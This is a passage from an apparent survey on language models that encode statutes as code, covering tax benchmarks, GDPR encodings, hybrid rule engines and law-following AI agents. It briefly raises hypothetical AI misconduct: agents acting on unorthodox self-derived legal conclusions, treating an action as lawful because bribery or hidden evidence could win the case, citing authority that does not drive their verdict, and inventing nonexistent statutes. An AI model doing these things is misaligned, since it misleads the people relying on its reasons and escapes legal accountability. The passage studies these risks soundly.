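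Vernie and Grabmair are also building a system that feeds such cases back to language models so that the models can improve their encodings. That could correct Kimi's mistake about the gym. But the law on police use is disputed, and if the models agree on one of its two readings, a court may later choose the other.

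## Language models that translate US tax law into code

Comparing encodings shows where they disagree, and testing them on a case with a known answer can show which is wrong. Tax law is a good source of such cases because a simple tax return has one correct amount. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced a benchmark of 376 cases called SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment). *LegalBench* (2023), a larger collection of legal tests for language models, includes it.

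SARA contains nine sections of the US Internal Revenue Code, on tax rates, marriage, dependants, deductions and employment. The researchers shortened the sections and removed references to anything outside the nine. For each subsection they wrote two short stories, one in which it applies and one in which it doesn't, and a law professor checked that the stories were plausible. This produced 276 yes-or-no cases. The researchers also combined pairs of these stories to make another 100 cases, in which the answer is the amount of tax someone owes.

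They also translated everything by hand into Prolog, the language of the nationality program, with one rule for each subsection. The program answers every case correctly, but this mainly shows that the cases are solvable, since people had already interpreted all the text.

The language models of 2020 did little better on SARA than a program that always gave the same answer. The best method got 55% of the yes-or-no test cases right, compared with 50% for a constant answer. For tax amounts, the researchers accepted any answer within $5,000 or 10% of the correct one, whichever was greater. The best method got 5 of the 20 test cases right, and a program that always answered $11,023 got 4. Removing the text of the statute barely changed the scores, so the models made little use of the law.

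Later models did use the statute, though often badly. *BLT* (2023) describes how GPT-3 often relied on the wrong part of a statute. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in a livestream that included a tax problem. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) identifies the problem as one from SARA and explains why GPT-4 got it wrong.

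### From a story to the tax due

An invented case shows how the Prolog program works. Ruth married Sam on 5 June 2004. On 9 March 2017 a court issued a decree of separate maintenance, under which a couple live apart without divorcing. Ruth's gross income in 2018 was $50,000. How much tax does she owe for 2018?

SARA gives each event a name and attaches facts to it. Somewhat simplified, Ruth's story becomes:

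```
marriage_(ruth_and_sam).
agent_(ruth_and_sam, ruth).
agent_(ruth_and_sam, sam).
start_(ruth_and_sam, "2004-06-05").

legal_separation_(decree).
patient_(decree, ruth_and_sam).
start_(decree, "2017-03-09").

income_(salary).
agent_(salary, ruth).
amount_(salary, 50000).
start_(salary, "2018-12-31").
```

The question becomes `tax(ruth, 2018, Amount)`, and Prolog searches the rules for a value of `Amount`:

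| What the program needs | Provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Ruth has a spouse at the end of 2018 | 7703(a)(1) | Yes |
| Whether an exception applies | 7703(a)(2) | Yes, the decree means that she does not count as married |
| Her taxable income | 63 and 151 | $50,000 − $12,000 standard deduction − $0 personal exemption = $38,000 |
| Her tax rates | 1(c) | Those for unmarried people |
| Her tax | 1(c)(2) | $3,315 + 28% of the $15,900 above $22,100 = $7,767 |

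SARA uses tax rates from the 1990s, so the real Ruth would have owed a different amount. If the program lacked the exception in section 7703(a)(2), it would use the rates for married people filing separately and return $8,241.50.

### Which parts the model translates

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested language models on the 100 tax-amount cases in three ways:

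- **Direct calculation.** The model reads the nine sections and the story and calculates the tax itself.
- **Translating statutes and facts.** The model reads the same text and writes a Prolog program containing the facts and whichever rules it considers relevant. A separate Prolog engine runs the program.
- **Translating facts only.** The engine already has the researchers' hand-written rules, and the model only has to write facts like Ruth's. It sees five similar cases with their hand-written translations, which another model has picked from the other 99.

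In the two translation settings, the system gives no answer if the program fails to run, returns something other than an amount, or takes more than ten seconds. The researchers also tried a stricter version that answers only if two independent attempts produce the same amount.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. But some errors cost a taxpayer more than others, so the researchers also estimated the average cost per case. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the whole overpayment. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct amount, whichever is greater, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, as in the tax code. Smaller understatements cost nothing. When the system gives no answer, the cost is $270, the official estimate of what an average American spends on filing a return. For Ruth, the formula gives:

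| System's answer | Cost |
|---|---|
| $7,767 (correct) | $0 |
| $8,241.50 | $474.50 |
| $4,000 | $0 |
| $0 | $1,553.40 |
| No answer | $270 |

The third row shows a weakness in the formula. Ruth would still owe the missing $3,767, probably with interest, but the formula treats that answer as no worse than the correct one. The researchers call the average cost the "break-even price", because a company that covered its customers' losses would have to charge at least that much.

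### Results by model

The table shows how many of the 100 cases each model got right, got wrong or left unanswered. The models marked "reasoning" write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

| Model | Direct calculation | Statutes and facts | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 13 / 87 / 0 | 2 / 17 / 81 | 42 / 38 / 20 |
| R1-Qwen, 32 billion (reasoning) | 38 / 62 / 0 | 1 / 2 / 97 | 47 / 33 / 20 |
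| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 43 / 56 | 70 / 27 / 3 |
| R1-Llama, 70 billion (reasoning) | 43 / 57 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 97 | 29 / 57 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion (reasoning) | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1, size undisclosed | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3, size undisclosed (reasoning) | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
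| GPT-5, size undisclosed | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Model size mattered most when the model had to translate the statutes. The two smaller reasoning models solved only one or two cases this way, and almost none of their programs ran. They got 38 and 43 cases right by direct calculation, so their main difficulty was writing a working program. DeepSeek-R1 solved 38 cases by translating the statutes, and o3 solved 75. Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since GPT-5 is newer than o3 but solved only 53.

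A program that runs can still give a wrong answer. When o3 translated the statutes and facts into code, 15 of the 90 answers were incorrect. Requiring two matching answers reduced the errors to 9 but left 26 cases unanswered. The only combination with no errors, which paired GPT-4.1's direct calculation with its translation of the facts, answered just 47 cases.

With the hand-written rules, ordinary chat models did better than reasoning models, except in the smallest pair. Jurayj and colleagues suspect that long chains of reasoning hurt performance when the task is mostly to copy a pattern. This setting also makes the task easier. The 100 cases recombine a shared set of stories, so some of the five examples may closely resemble the test case.

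The lowest break-even price was $15.78, for GPT-5 translating facts only. The paper's discussion gives this price for the version that requires two matching answers, but its results table lists $29.28 for that version. Neither figure includes the cost of translating the statutes by hand. The break-even price depends heavily on how large the errors are. Direct calculations by o3 had a break-even price of $6,431.84, although o3 got more cases right than GPT-4.1, whose price was $532.84.

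### Tax forms and newer models

No SARA scores appear to be public for models released since mid-2026, but *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, October 2026) had models translate US tax forms and their official instructions into code. According to the paper, the government's hand-built filing system, Direct File, took more than two years to build and cost $16 million.

Their method writes a separate function for each box, or "cell", of a form. One cell, for example, limits the deduction for state and local taxes in 2025. For most taxpayers the limit is:

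```python
cap = max(10_000, 40_000 - 0.30 * max(0, income - 500_000))
```

With an income of $550,000, the limit is $25,000. The program fills in sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free, hand-written tax program, and compares every cell with the expected value. When a cell differs, a model rewrites only that cell's function. The researchers tested the finished code on separate returns that accountants had written. They compared this method with three others: calculation without code, code written in a single pass, and general debugging, in which the model revises the whole program.

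| Model | No code | No code, with web search | Code in one pass | Code after cell repair | Code after general debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not tested | 62.5% | 85% | 95% |

These are the percentages of 2025 returns with every cell correct. Han and colleagues emphasise the difference between GPT-6's 66% without code and 100% with it. They report a test set of 51 returns, but the percentages without code are all multiples of 2, as they would be with 50 returns, and those with code are multiples of 2.5, as they would be with 40. If the two groups covered different returns, that may explain part of the difference, but the gap is large enough that code probably did help.

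On tax forms for 2024, GPT-5.5 with cell repair got 91% of cells right but only 35% of returns, mainly because an error in the line that computes the refund made every return with a refund wrong.

The researchers also asked Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to prove mathematically that 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions always give the same results as the hand-written versions. It proved this for 43 functions and found inputs for which the other seven gave different results. Six of the differences were Opus's mistakes, and the seventh was a mistake in the hand-written code, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the instructions specify $200,000. Ordinary tests can miss such errors, since even the full test set ran only about 73% of the program's branches.

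These results are weak evidence of how well language models can translate statutes. The tax authority writes its forms for ordinary taxpayers, and government lawyers settle most questions of interpretation before a rule appears on a form.

### Similar structure, different outcomes

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) worked from the law itself, using 95 decision models that run on a Dutch government website. People use the site to find out whether they need a permit for an activity that affects the environment. One model determines whether someone who plans a wind turbine must notify the authorities. They must do so if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea.

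Graus gave GPT-5.1 the relevant articles and one example, and asked it to produce each decision model. In some runs he also labeled who does what to whom in the legal text. In others he added a list of the questions in the official model and the answers it can produce. The list made the results resemble the official models 37% to 54% more closely, while the labels alone helped only modestly.

On average, though, the generated models gave the official answer in only 51% to 53% of test scenarios. Nearly half of the official models answer yes or no, so guessing would also get many scenarios right. A generated model could resemble the official one and still give different answers. If it left out the "not" in the last condition for wind turbines, for example, its diagram would look the same, but no turbine on land would require notification. Models with different structures could also give the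 same answers, because many official models contain steps that only pass a value along, and GPT-5.1 often dropped them. The comparison of encodings of EU law found the same mismatch between structure and outcome.

Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, report a much higher figure, but for a different task. They had language models translate 13 US states' data breach notification laws into Python, and the code passed 89.4% of the tests. In Maryland, for example, a company may delay the notice if the police decide that it would impede a criminal investigation, but must send it as soon as reasonably practicable once the police lift their objection. The code represents the first rule as a permission and the second as an obligation, and records the link between them.

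The conditions remain English phrases inside the code, so the program can list a company's duties and show how they connect. It cannot determine from the facts of a breach whether the company may still wait. The tests checked whether the code recorded each element correctly, so 89.4% is not comparable with Graus's results.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Statutes often attach exceptions to exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well language models apply such chains. The authors work at Aethis, a company whose product uses language models to write rules and a solver to apply them, and they compare that product with the models. One of their tests is an invented law on spacecraft crews, which includes this requirement:

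```
flight-ready
    if  (hours >= 500 and has_licence)
    or  (age >= 60 and not orbital_mission)
    or  hours >= 1000
```

In the law's text, the second line is an exemption for older people that does not apply to orbital missions, and the third is an override for veterans. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through the third line. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant every time. It answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. The researchers ran the other seven ten times each, and it got all 70 attempts wrong.

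A longer prompt that warned about exceptions made the results worse overall. Opus wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but wrongly accepted 20.

By April, without any announced change to the model, Opus got 67 of the 68 scenarios right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Simpson and colleagues argue that an agency cannot rely on an accuracy figure that changes without notice. This is a stronger argument for their approach than the perfect scores they report for their own product. The product's rules also supplied the answer key in the main tests, so a perfect score there shows only that the solver applied them consistently.

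Two other tests provide better evidence. In one, the researchers wrote down the expected answers and their reasons for 20 new insurance scenarios before running the solver. The product and GPT-5.4 on its low reasoning setting got all 20 right, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. In the other, which used 949 cases from *LegalBench*, the product scored 94.8% and Opus 4.7 scored about 93%. In that test the product also relied on a language model to extract the facts, and the company had refined its instructions on other cases from the same tasks.

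The paper corrects earlier versions of the study. It withdraws a claim that GPT-5.4 did badly at low reasoning effort, because a new run got all 11 scenarios right instead of 7. It also reports that a fault in the test software had lowered GPT-5.3's score from 64% to 27%. The paper covers models available by April 2026, and no results on its scenarios appear to exist for later ones.

### When the checkers are also models

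In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had language models check one another's work. One model wrote a story about a GDPR article and encoded a set of rules and the relevant facts. Four others scored the story's realism and the code's form, logic and legal accuracy, and sent back comments. A sample passed when its average score exceeded 70 out of 100. Of the 400 samples that passed, human annotators selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad. A legal expert then reviewed their judgements.

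The models did well when a right depended on a short list of conditions. For example, people can demand a portable copy of their data under Article 20 if the processing is automated and is based on consent or a contract. In one story, a fitness app offers a departing customer only screenshots and PDF summaries. The encoding gave the correct result, that she still has the right even though the company has not respected it.

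Other samples contained serious errors that all four checkers missed. In one, a manufacturer hires an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators. The provider may process their medical data under an exception for health professionals. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the workers' anxiety scores and medication details. The encoding treated the whole programme as one activity, so the provider's exception also covered the employer. The rules were consistent and ran without problems, but they permitted something the GDPR forbids.

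### Four kinds of error

The errors in these studies fall into four classes, and a test that catches one class can miss another.

| Error | How it shows up | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed exception | Correct answers in ordinary cases, wrong ones for the people the exception covers | A test case for each exception |
| Wrong scope | A rule or exception applies to the wrong person, purpose or period | Cases with several parties; a lawyer's review |
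| Invented predicate | The program stops, or ignores a fact without warning | An automatic check of names against a fixed list |
| Correct translation of a contested reading | No error in any test that assumes the same reading | Comparison with independent encodings; a lawyer or court |

SARA's paired stories are a good way to find missed exceptions, because every subsection has a case in which it applies. Few taxpayers fall under any given exception, so random test returns are a poor way to find them.

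An error in a rule's scope is harder to find because someone has to think of a person the rule wrongly covers. Any test with only the health provider would have passed, and the error appeared only when the employer asked for the same data. Requiring each rule to name the organisation and its purpose would make this mistake less likely. Lawyers could also check the rules before they become code. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model turns Article 6 of the GDPR into plain if-then rules as well as code, and legal experts correct them.

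A predicate is the name of a property or relation in a logic program, such as `legal_separation_` in Ruth's case. If a model wrote `separated_by_court_` instead, no rule would use that fact. Prolog would find no legal separation, treat Ruth as married and return $8,241.50, as if the exception were missing. If the model made up a name in a rule instead, Prolog would normally stop with an error, which the tax study counts as no answer. SARA has only 61 basic predicates for describing cases, so software can reject any fact that uses another name. The same check would have caught many of the inconsistent names in the translations of the telecommunications code, but it can't detect a valid name used in the wrong place.

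Contested readings are the hardest to test for, because the answer key usually adopts one of them. They hardly arise in SARA, whose editors removed most ambiguity from the statutes. One of Nguyen and colleagues' problem cases comes close to a contested reading. A customer of an online pharmacy left the box for marketing emails unticked, but the model recorded as a fact that the emails were "necessary for legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data. The reviewers found little support for this, given the customer's choice. A lawyer for the pharmacy could still defend it, because the GDPR's preamble allows that direct marketing may serve a legitimate interest. The model entered the conclusion as a fact, so the engine took it as given, and a reader who checked only the rules would not see that it was open to dispute.

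## Do language models make formal rules unnecessary for AI that must obey the law?

A language model that can translate a statute into code can also read it, and most recent proposals for making AI systems obey the law rely on the model reading the law. Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, argues that developers can't write "if-then" rules in advance for everything an AI system might do, just as the parties to a contract can't list everything that might happen. The law deals with this through standards such as reasonable care, which people learn from examples and extend to new situations. Nay wants AI systems to learn standards this way, from statutes, court decisions and contracts. His approach assumes that a model can learn what a standard means from its past applications, and that a court, or failing that a legal expert, can check the result.

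*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents that can do anything on a computer that a human expert can, and that developers design these agents to refuse illegal instructions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The proposal assumes that an agent can find the laws that apply, reason about them, notice when they change and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers hard-coding a few rules, but O'Keefe and colleagues think current models make this unnecessary.

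Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* and do not settle on one method. They write that language models let machines work in the language people use to write law, but they also list legal coding, formal models of argument and combinations of the two approaches as ways to build law-abiding systems.

### Why encoding might be wasted labour

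An agent that has to obey roughly the same laws as a person would need a very large amount of law encoded. The US Code of Federal Regulations alone has more than 180,000 pages. Experienced encoders reportedly manage at most five pages a day, so one person would need over 160 years to encode it. A team of 160 could do it in a year, which a government could afford, but the regulations would change in the meantime.

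Lawyers may also be unable to read the formal version of a rule. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces an eight-variable formula for the invented rule that anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. Wiles favours formal rules but concedes that no lawyer will ever write such a formula.

Encoding helps least with standards, because someone still has to decide whether a label such as "reasonable" applies. Language models can attempt that decision. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of how people judge whether someone who skipped a precaution was negligent. Human jurors gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and so did the language models. Most scholars think cost and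 effectiveness should matter more, so the models may have reproduced a human mistake. But their similarity to jurors would be useful to a company trying to predict a jury's decision.

The remaining argument is that models keep improving. *Law-Following AI* cites results from *LegalBench* in which GPT-4 applied rules correctly to facts 82.2% of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to look up the law with search tools, and do not claim that these results were good enough. According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-5 later scored almost 20 percentage points higher on the benchmark than GPT-3.5.

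### Why formal rules might matter more than before

Bench-Capon argued that there was not yet a real alternative to systems built on legal knowledge for supporting legal decisions and predicting their outcomes. He was comparing these systems with programs that learn from large datasets, when language models could barely use a statute, so later writers have had to argue the point again.

Wiles starts from the fact that nobody can fully inspect how a language model reaches a conclusion. Governments can't read their citizens' minds either, so they state what people must, may and must not do, and check whether they comply. If the rules are written in a formal language, a program can check an AI system's conduct in the same way, without inspecting how the system works inside. Wiles's example is a robotic guard dog whose contract forms part of its operating code, so each action comes with the rule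 that justified it.

Formal rules also give the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and a solver can check them for contradictions before anyone relies on them. Simpson and colleagues argue that a team can write and review a set of rules once and then apply it to any number of cases at almost no cost, while a model that rereads the statute for each case can make a new mistake each time. Formal rules don't remove doubts about what the statute means, but a lawyer can examine the interpretation written into them.

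This depends on getting the rules right. Wiles asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four English legal statements into code. Three translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong norm. Two of these imposed an obligation on the wrong people, one of them despite a code comment that stated the correct expectation. Newer models translate more accurately but still make mistakes. Wiles proposes formalizing only law that can be formalized and ought to run as a program.

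### Dividing the work

In a hybrid system, a language model reads the text and the facts, and a rule engine draws the conclusions. Simpson and colleagues' company is trying out such a product on British immigration cases, in which solicitors still make the decisions.

The duty to report a data breach shows how such a system could work. Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation in control of personal data to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. There is no duty if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An organisation that notifies late must explain why. In simplified form:

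```
x must notify the authority of breach b by time t
    if x controls the data in b
    and x became aware of b at time a
    and t is 72 hours after a
    and not [b is unlikely to put people at risk]

x must explain the delay
    if x had to notify the authority of b by time t
    and x notified the authority after t
```

Negation as failure works well here because the organisation has to notify unless someone shows that a risk is unlikely. The GDPR's preamble also calls for the organisation to demonstrate that the exception applies. The hours must be counted carefully, because a 1971 EU regulation on time limits excludes the hour in which the triggering event occurs.

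Suppose that an AI agent handles security incidents for an online shop. At 09:10 on Friday 6 March 2026, monitoring software reports that 4,000 customer records are going to an unknown address. At 16:40 a technician confirms that an intruder has copied them. The model reads the alert and the technician's note, and the engine applies the rules. The system might leave this record:

| Step | Entry | Supplied by |
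|---|---|---|
| Rule | Article 33, as worded on 6 March 2026 | Encoding that the shop's lawyer approved |
| Breach | An intruder copied 4,000 customer records | Model, citing the technician's note |
| Time of awareness | Friday, 16:40 | Model, citing the same note |
| Risk to people unlikely? | Not shown; the records include bank details | Model, citing the database description |
| Duty | Notify by Monday 9 March, 17:00 | Rule engine |
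| Action | Notification sent on Monday at 12:00 | Agent's log |

The engine calculated the deadline only from the entries in this table, so a regulator who disputes an entry can change it and see the resulting deadline. A language model working alone could produce a similar table, but its answer would not necessarily be calculated from the entries.

### Where the record could be wrong

The time at which the shop became aware is open to dispute. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. A regulator might decide that the 09:10 alert was enough to make the shop reasonably certain. The deadline would then have been Monday at 10:00, and the shop would have missed it by two hours.

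A mistake about risk could be worse. Suppose the shop had encrypted the records, so the model enters "risk unlikely" and the engine cancels the duty to notify. If the shop kept the decryption key on the same server, the intruder may be able to read the records, but no rule covers where the key is kept. The shop's lawyer could add rules for this and similar cases, although no list will cover every breach. A sensible precaution would be to let the model trigger the duty on its own but require a person to approve any finding that cancels it, since an unnecessary notification usually does less harm than a missing one.

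The encoding also omits the duty to notify "without undue delay", so an agent given only Monday's deadline might wait until then when it could have notified on Saturday. Two further provisions require the shop to document every breach, even one it doesn't have to report, and to tell its customers if the risk to them is high. If nobody encoded these duties, the record would still look complete.

### Consistency

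Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked who should win. When asked exactly the same question again, the models sometimes chose a different side, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also reports unstable answers to questions about the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts.

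Judges might also disagree about such hard questions, and these models date from 2024. But an appeal can resolve a disagreement between judges, whereas nobody may notice that a company's agents treated two customers with identical claims differently.

A model's answers can also change over time without any announced change to it, as Claude Opus 4.6's did on the spacecraft scenarios. In a hybrid system, such changes can still affect entries like "aware" and "unlikely", but not the rules or the deadline calculation.

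### Stated reasons

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests whether the legal authority that a language model cites affects its verdict. The researchers kept the facts the same, replaced the statute or precedent with an unrelated one, and decoded the model's verdict from its internal activity. The seven models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but replacing the authority often left the verdict unchanged.

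| Type of case | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Holdings of American court decisions | 0% to 22% |
| European Court of Human Rights and US Supreme Court cases | 30% to 77% |
| Contract terms | 43% to 50% |

An agent built on such a model might cite Article 33 correctly but reach the same conclusion if an unrelated article replaced it. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 70 billion parameters and publicly available weights, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. In some cases, the facts may also have pointed strongly to one result regardless of the legal authority cited.

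A rule engine doesn't have this problem with its rules, because replacing a rule changes what the engine can derive. But when a model enters "risk unlikely", the reasons it gives may still differ from the actual basis for that entry.

Wrong citations are another problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes models taking the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals over public contracts. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written test, and some cited statutes that don't exist. The examiners rated their style and language very highly, which could make such errors easier to overlook.

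### Keeping up with the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline in Article 33 to 96 hours and requiring notification only of breaches likely to result in a high risk. Changing the deadline in the encoding means replacing one number, but the other change reverses the default. The original wording requires notification unless someone shows that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, someone would first have to show that a high risk is likely. A programmer who edited only the text inside the "not" would leave the burden of proof on the wrong side. The encoding would also have to keep the old rule for earlier breaches.

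Models that read the law directly need maintenance too. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in legislatures and courts updating the law themselves, but warn that developers will have to get frequent changes into their systems and update their tests. A model that learned "72 hours" in training may keep using that figure after the law changes unless it looks up the current text. Adding a new text to a database still takes much less work than revising and testing rules, so maintenance is a strong argument against encoding the law.

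The work of encoding law as formal rules is a weaker objection to using them than it was, because language models that can read statutes can also draft the rules. Encoding can be worth the effort when the answer is a number. With hand-written tax rules, Jurayj and colleagues reduced the estimated cost of errors and unanswered cases to well below what an average American spends on filing a return.

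### Commercial checks

Some companies sell software that leaves the answering to a language model and then checks the answer against formal rules. Amazon has offered such a service, Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables and rules, which the customer can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, a model translates the answer into logic, and a solver compares it with the rules. If the shop had encoded Article 33 this way, the results might be:

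| Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "This breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so we need not notify." | Follows from the rules |
| "We lost fewer than 500 records, so we need not notify." | Possible, but does not follow |
| "This breach puts customers at risk, but we need not notify." | Contradicts the rules |

The check is useful for the second answer, because Article 33 has no minimum number of records and a hurried employee might not know that. The first answer passes even if the risk is serious, because the solver treats the chatbot's premise as true.

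Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy, which is its own best-case figure. It doesn't measure whether the customer's policy is lawful. A check could confirm that every answer a chatbot gives matches a policy that misstates the GDPR.

### An agent that meets thousands of statutes

No company will encode every law that its agents might encounter, so it has to decide which ones are worth the effort. The main considerations are how exact the law is, how often the agent will apply it and how much harm an error would do. For an online shop in the EU, the result might be:

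| Law | Treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax | Rule engine | Exact, and applies to every sale |
| 14-day right to cancel an online purchase | Engine for the deadline, model for exceptions such as custom-made goods | Partly exact |
| Ban on misleading advertising | Model, with a person reviewing doubtful cases | A standard that depends on context |
| Labelling rules in a country with few customers | Model that looks up the current text | Too rarely needed to repay encoding |
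| Ban on paying people on a sanctions list | A block in the payment system | Serious, and easy to check against a list |

Regimentation, in the last row, works because the payment system can block a transfer. The approaches in the other rows depend on the agent noticing that the law applies, which depends largely on the model. An agent that doesn't recognise a product as a medical device won't consult the rules on medical devices, however well they are encoded. The ability to find relevant law is therefore more important than the benchmarks for applying it suggest.

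The agent also has to know which country's law to apply. The shop might be in France, its server in Ireland, its customer in Germany and the agent's developer in California. Kolt and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

Designers must also decide how strictly an AI should obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think it much more important that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and would sometimes let an agent take an action it thinks may be illegal. A language model can weigh that risk in context, whereas a programmer has to write any tolerance into a rule engine, as the designers of red-light cameras did. Participants in the 2025 workshop raised the related concern that automated compliance could fully apply rules that regulators rarely enforce and that legislators never meant anyone to apply so aggressively.

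### Who settles what a rule means

An official database can establish which text is in force. A column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, calls for a single repository of every instrument that binds people in India, in a markup language that compliance software can use. A regulator could go further and publish an encoding of the 72-hour rule, including how to count the hours. But the encoding could not settle in advance what counts as "aware" or "unlikely" in every case, and people would still need to be able to challenge the regulator's reading in court.

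Until a court rules, an agent needs some way to choose a reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reasoning, but fear that this could lead it to act on radically unorthodox conclusions. Their alternative is for the agent to predict what a court would decide. That ties it to an institution with authority, but many rules that bind governments are unlikely ever to come before a court. The agent also shouldn't count an action as lawful because it could win the case by bribing the judge or hiding the evidence.

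Whoever approves an encoding faces similar problems. Independent encodings of the same provision often conflict, and a company that chooses among them will be tempted to pick the one that imposes the fewest duties on it. If the government chooses, its agents may be unable to question the government's view of its own powers. Presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether American law could require government agents to refuse one they judge to be wrong.

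A trial judge's ruling normally has limited reach, but a mistaken one could do far more harm if every AI agent in the country followed it at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving disputes about the law that governs such agents to panels of trial judges drawn at random from across the country, modeled on the three-judge panels that already hear certain American election cases.
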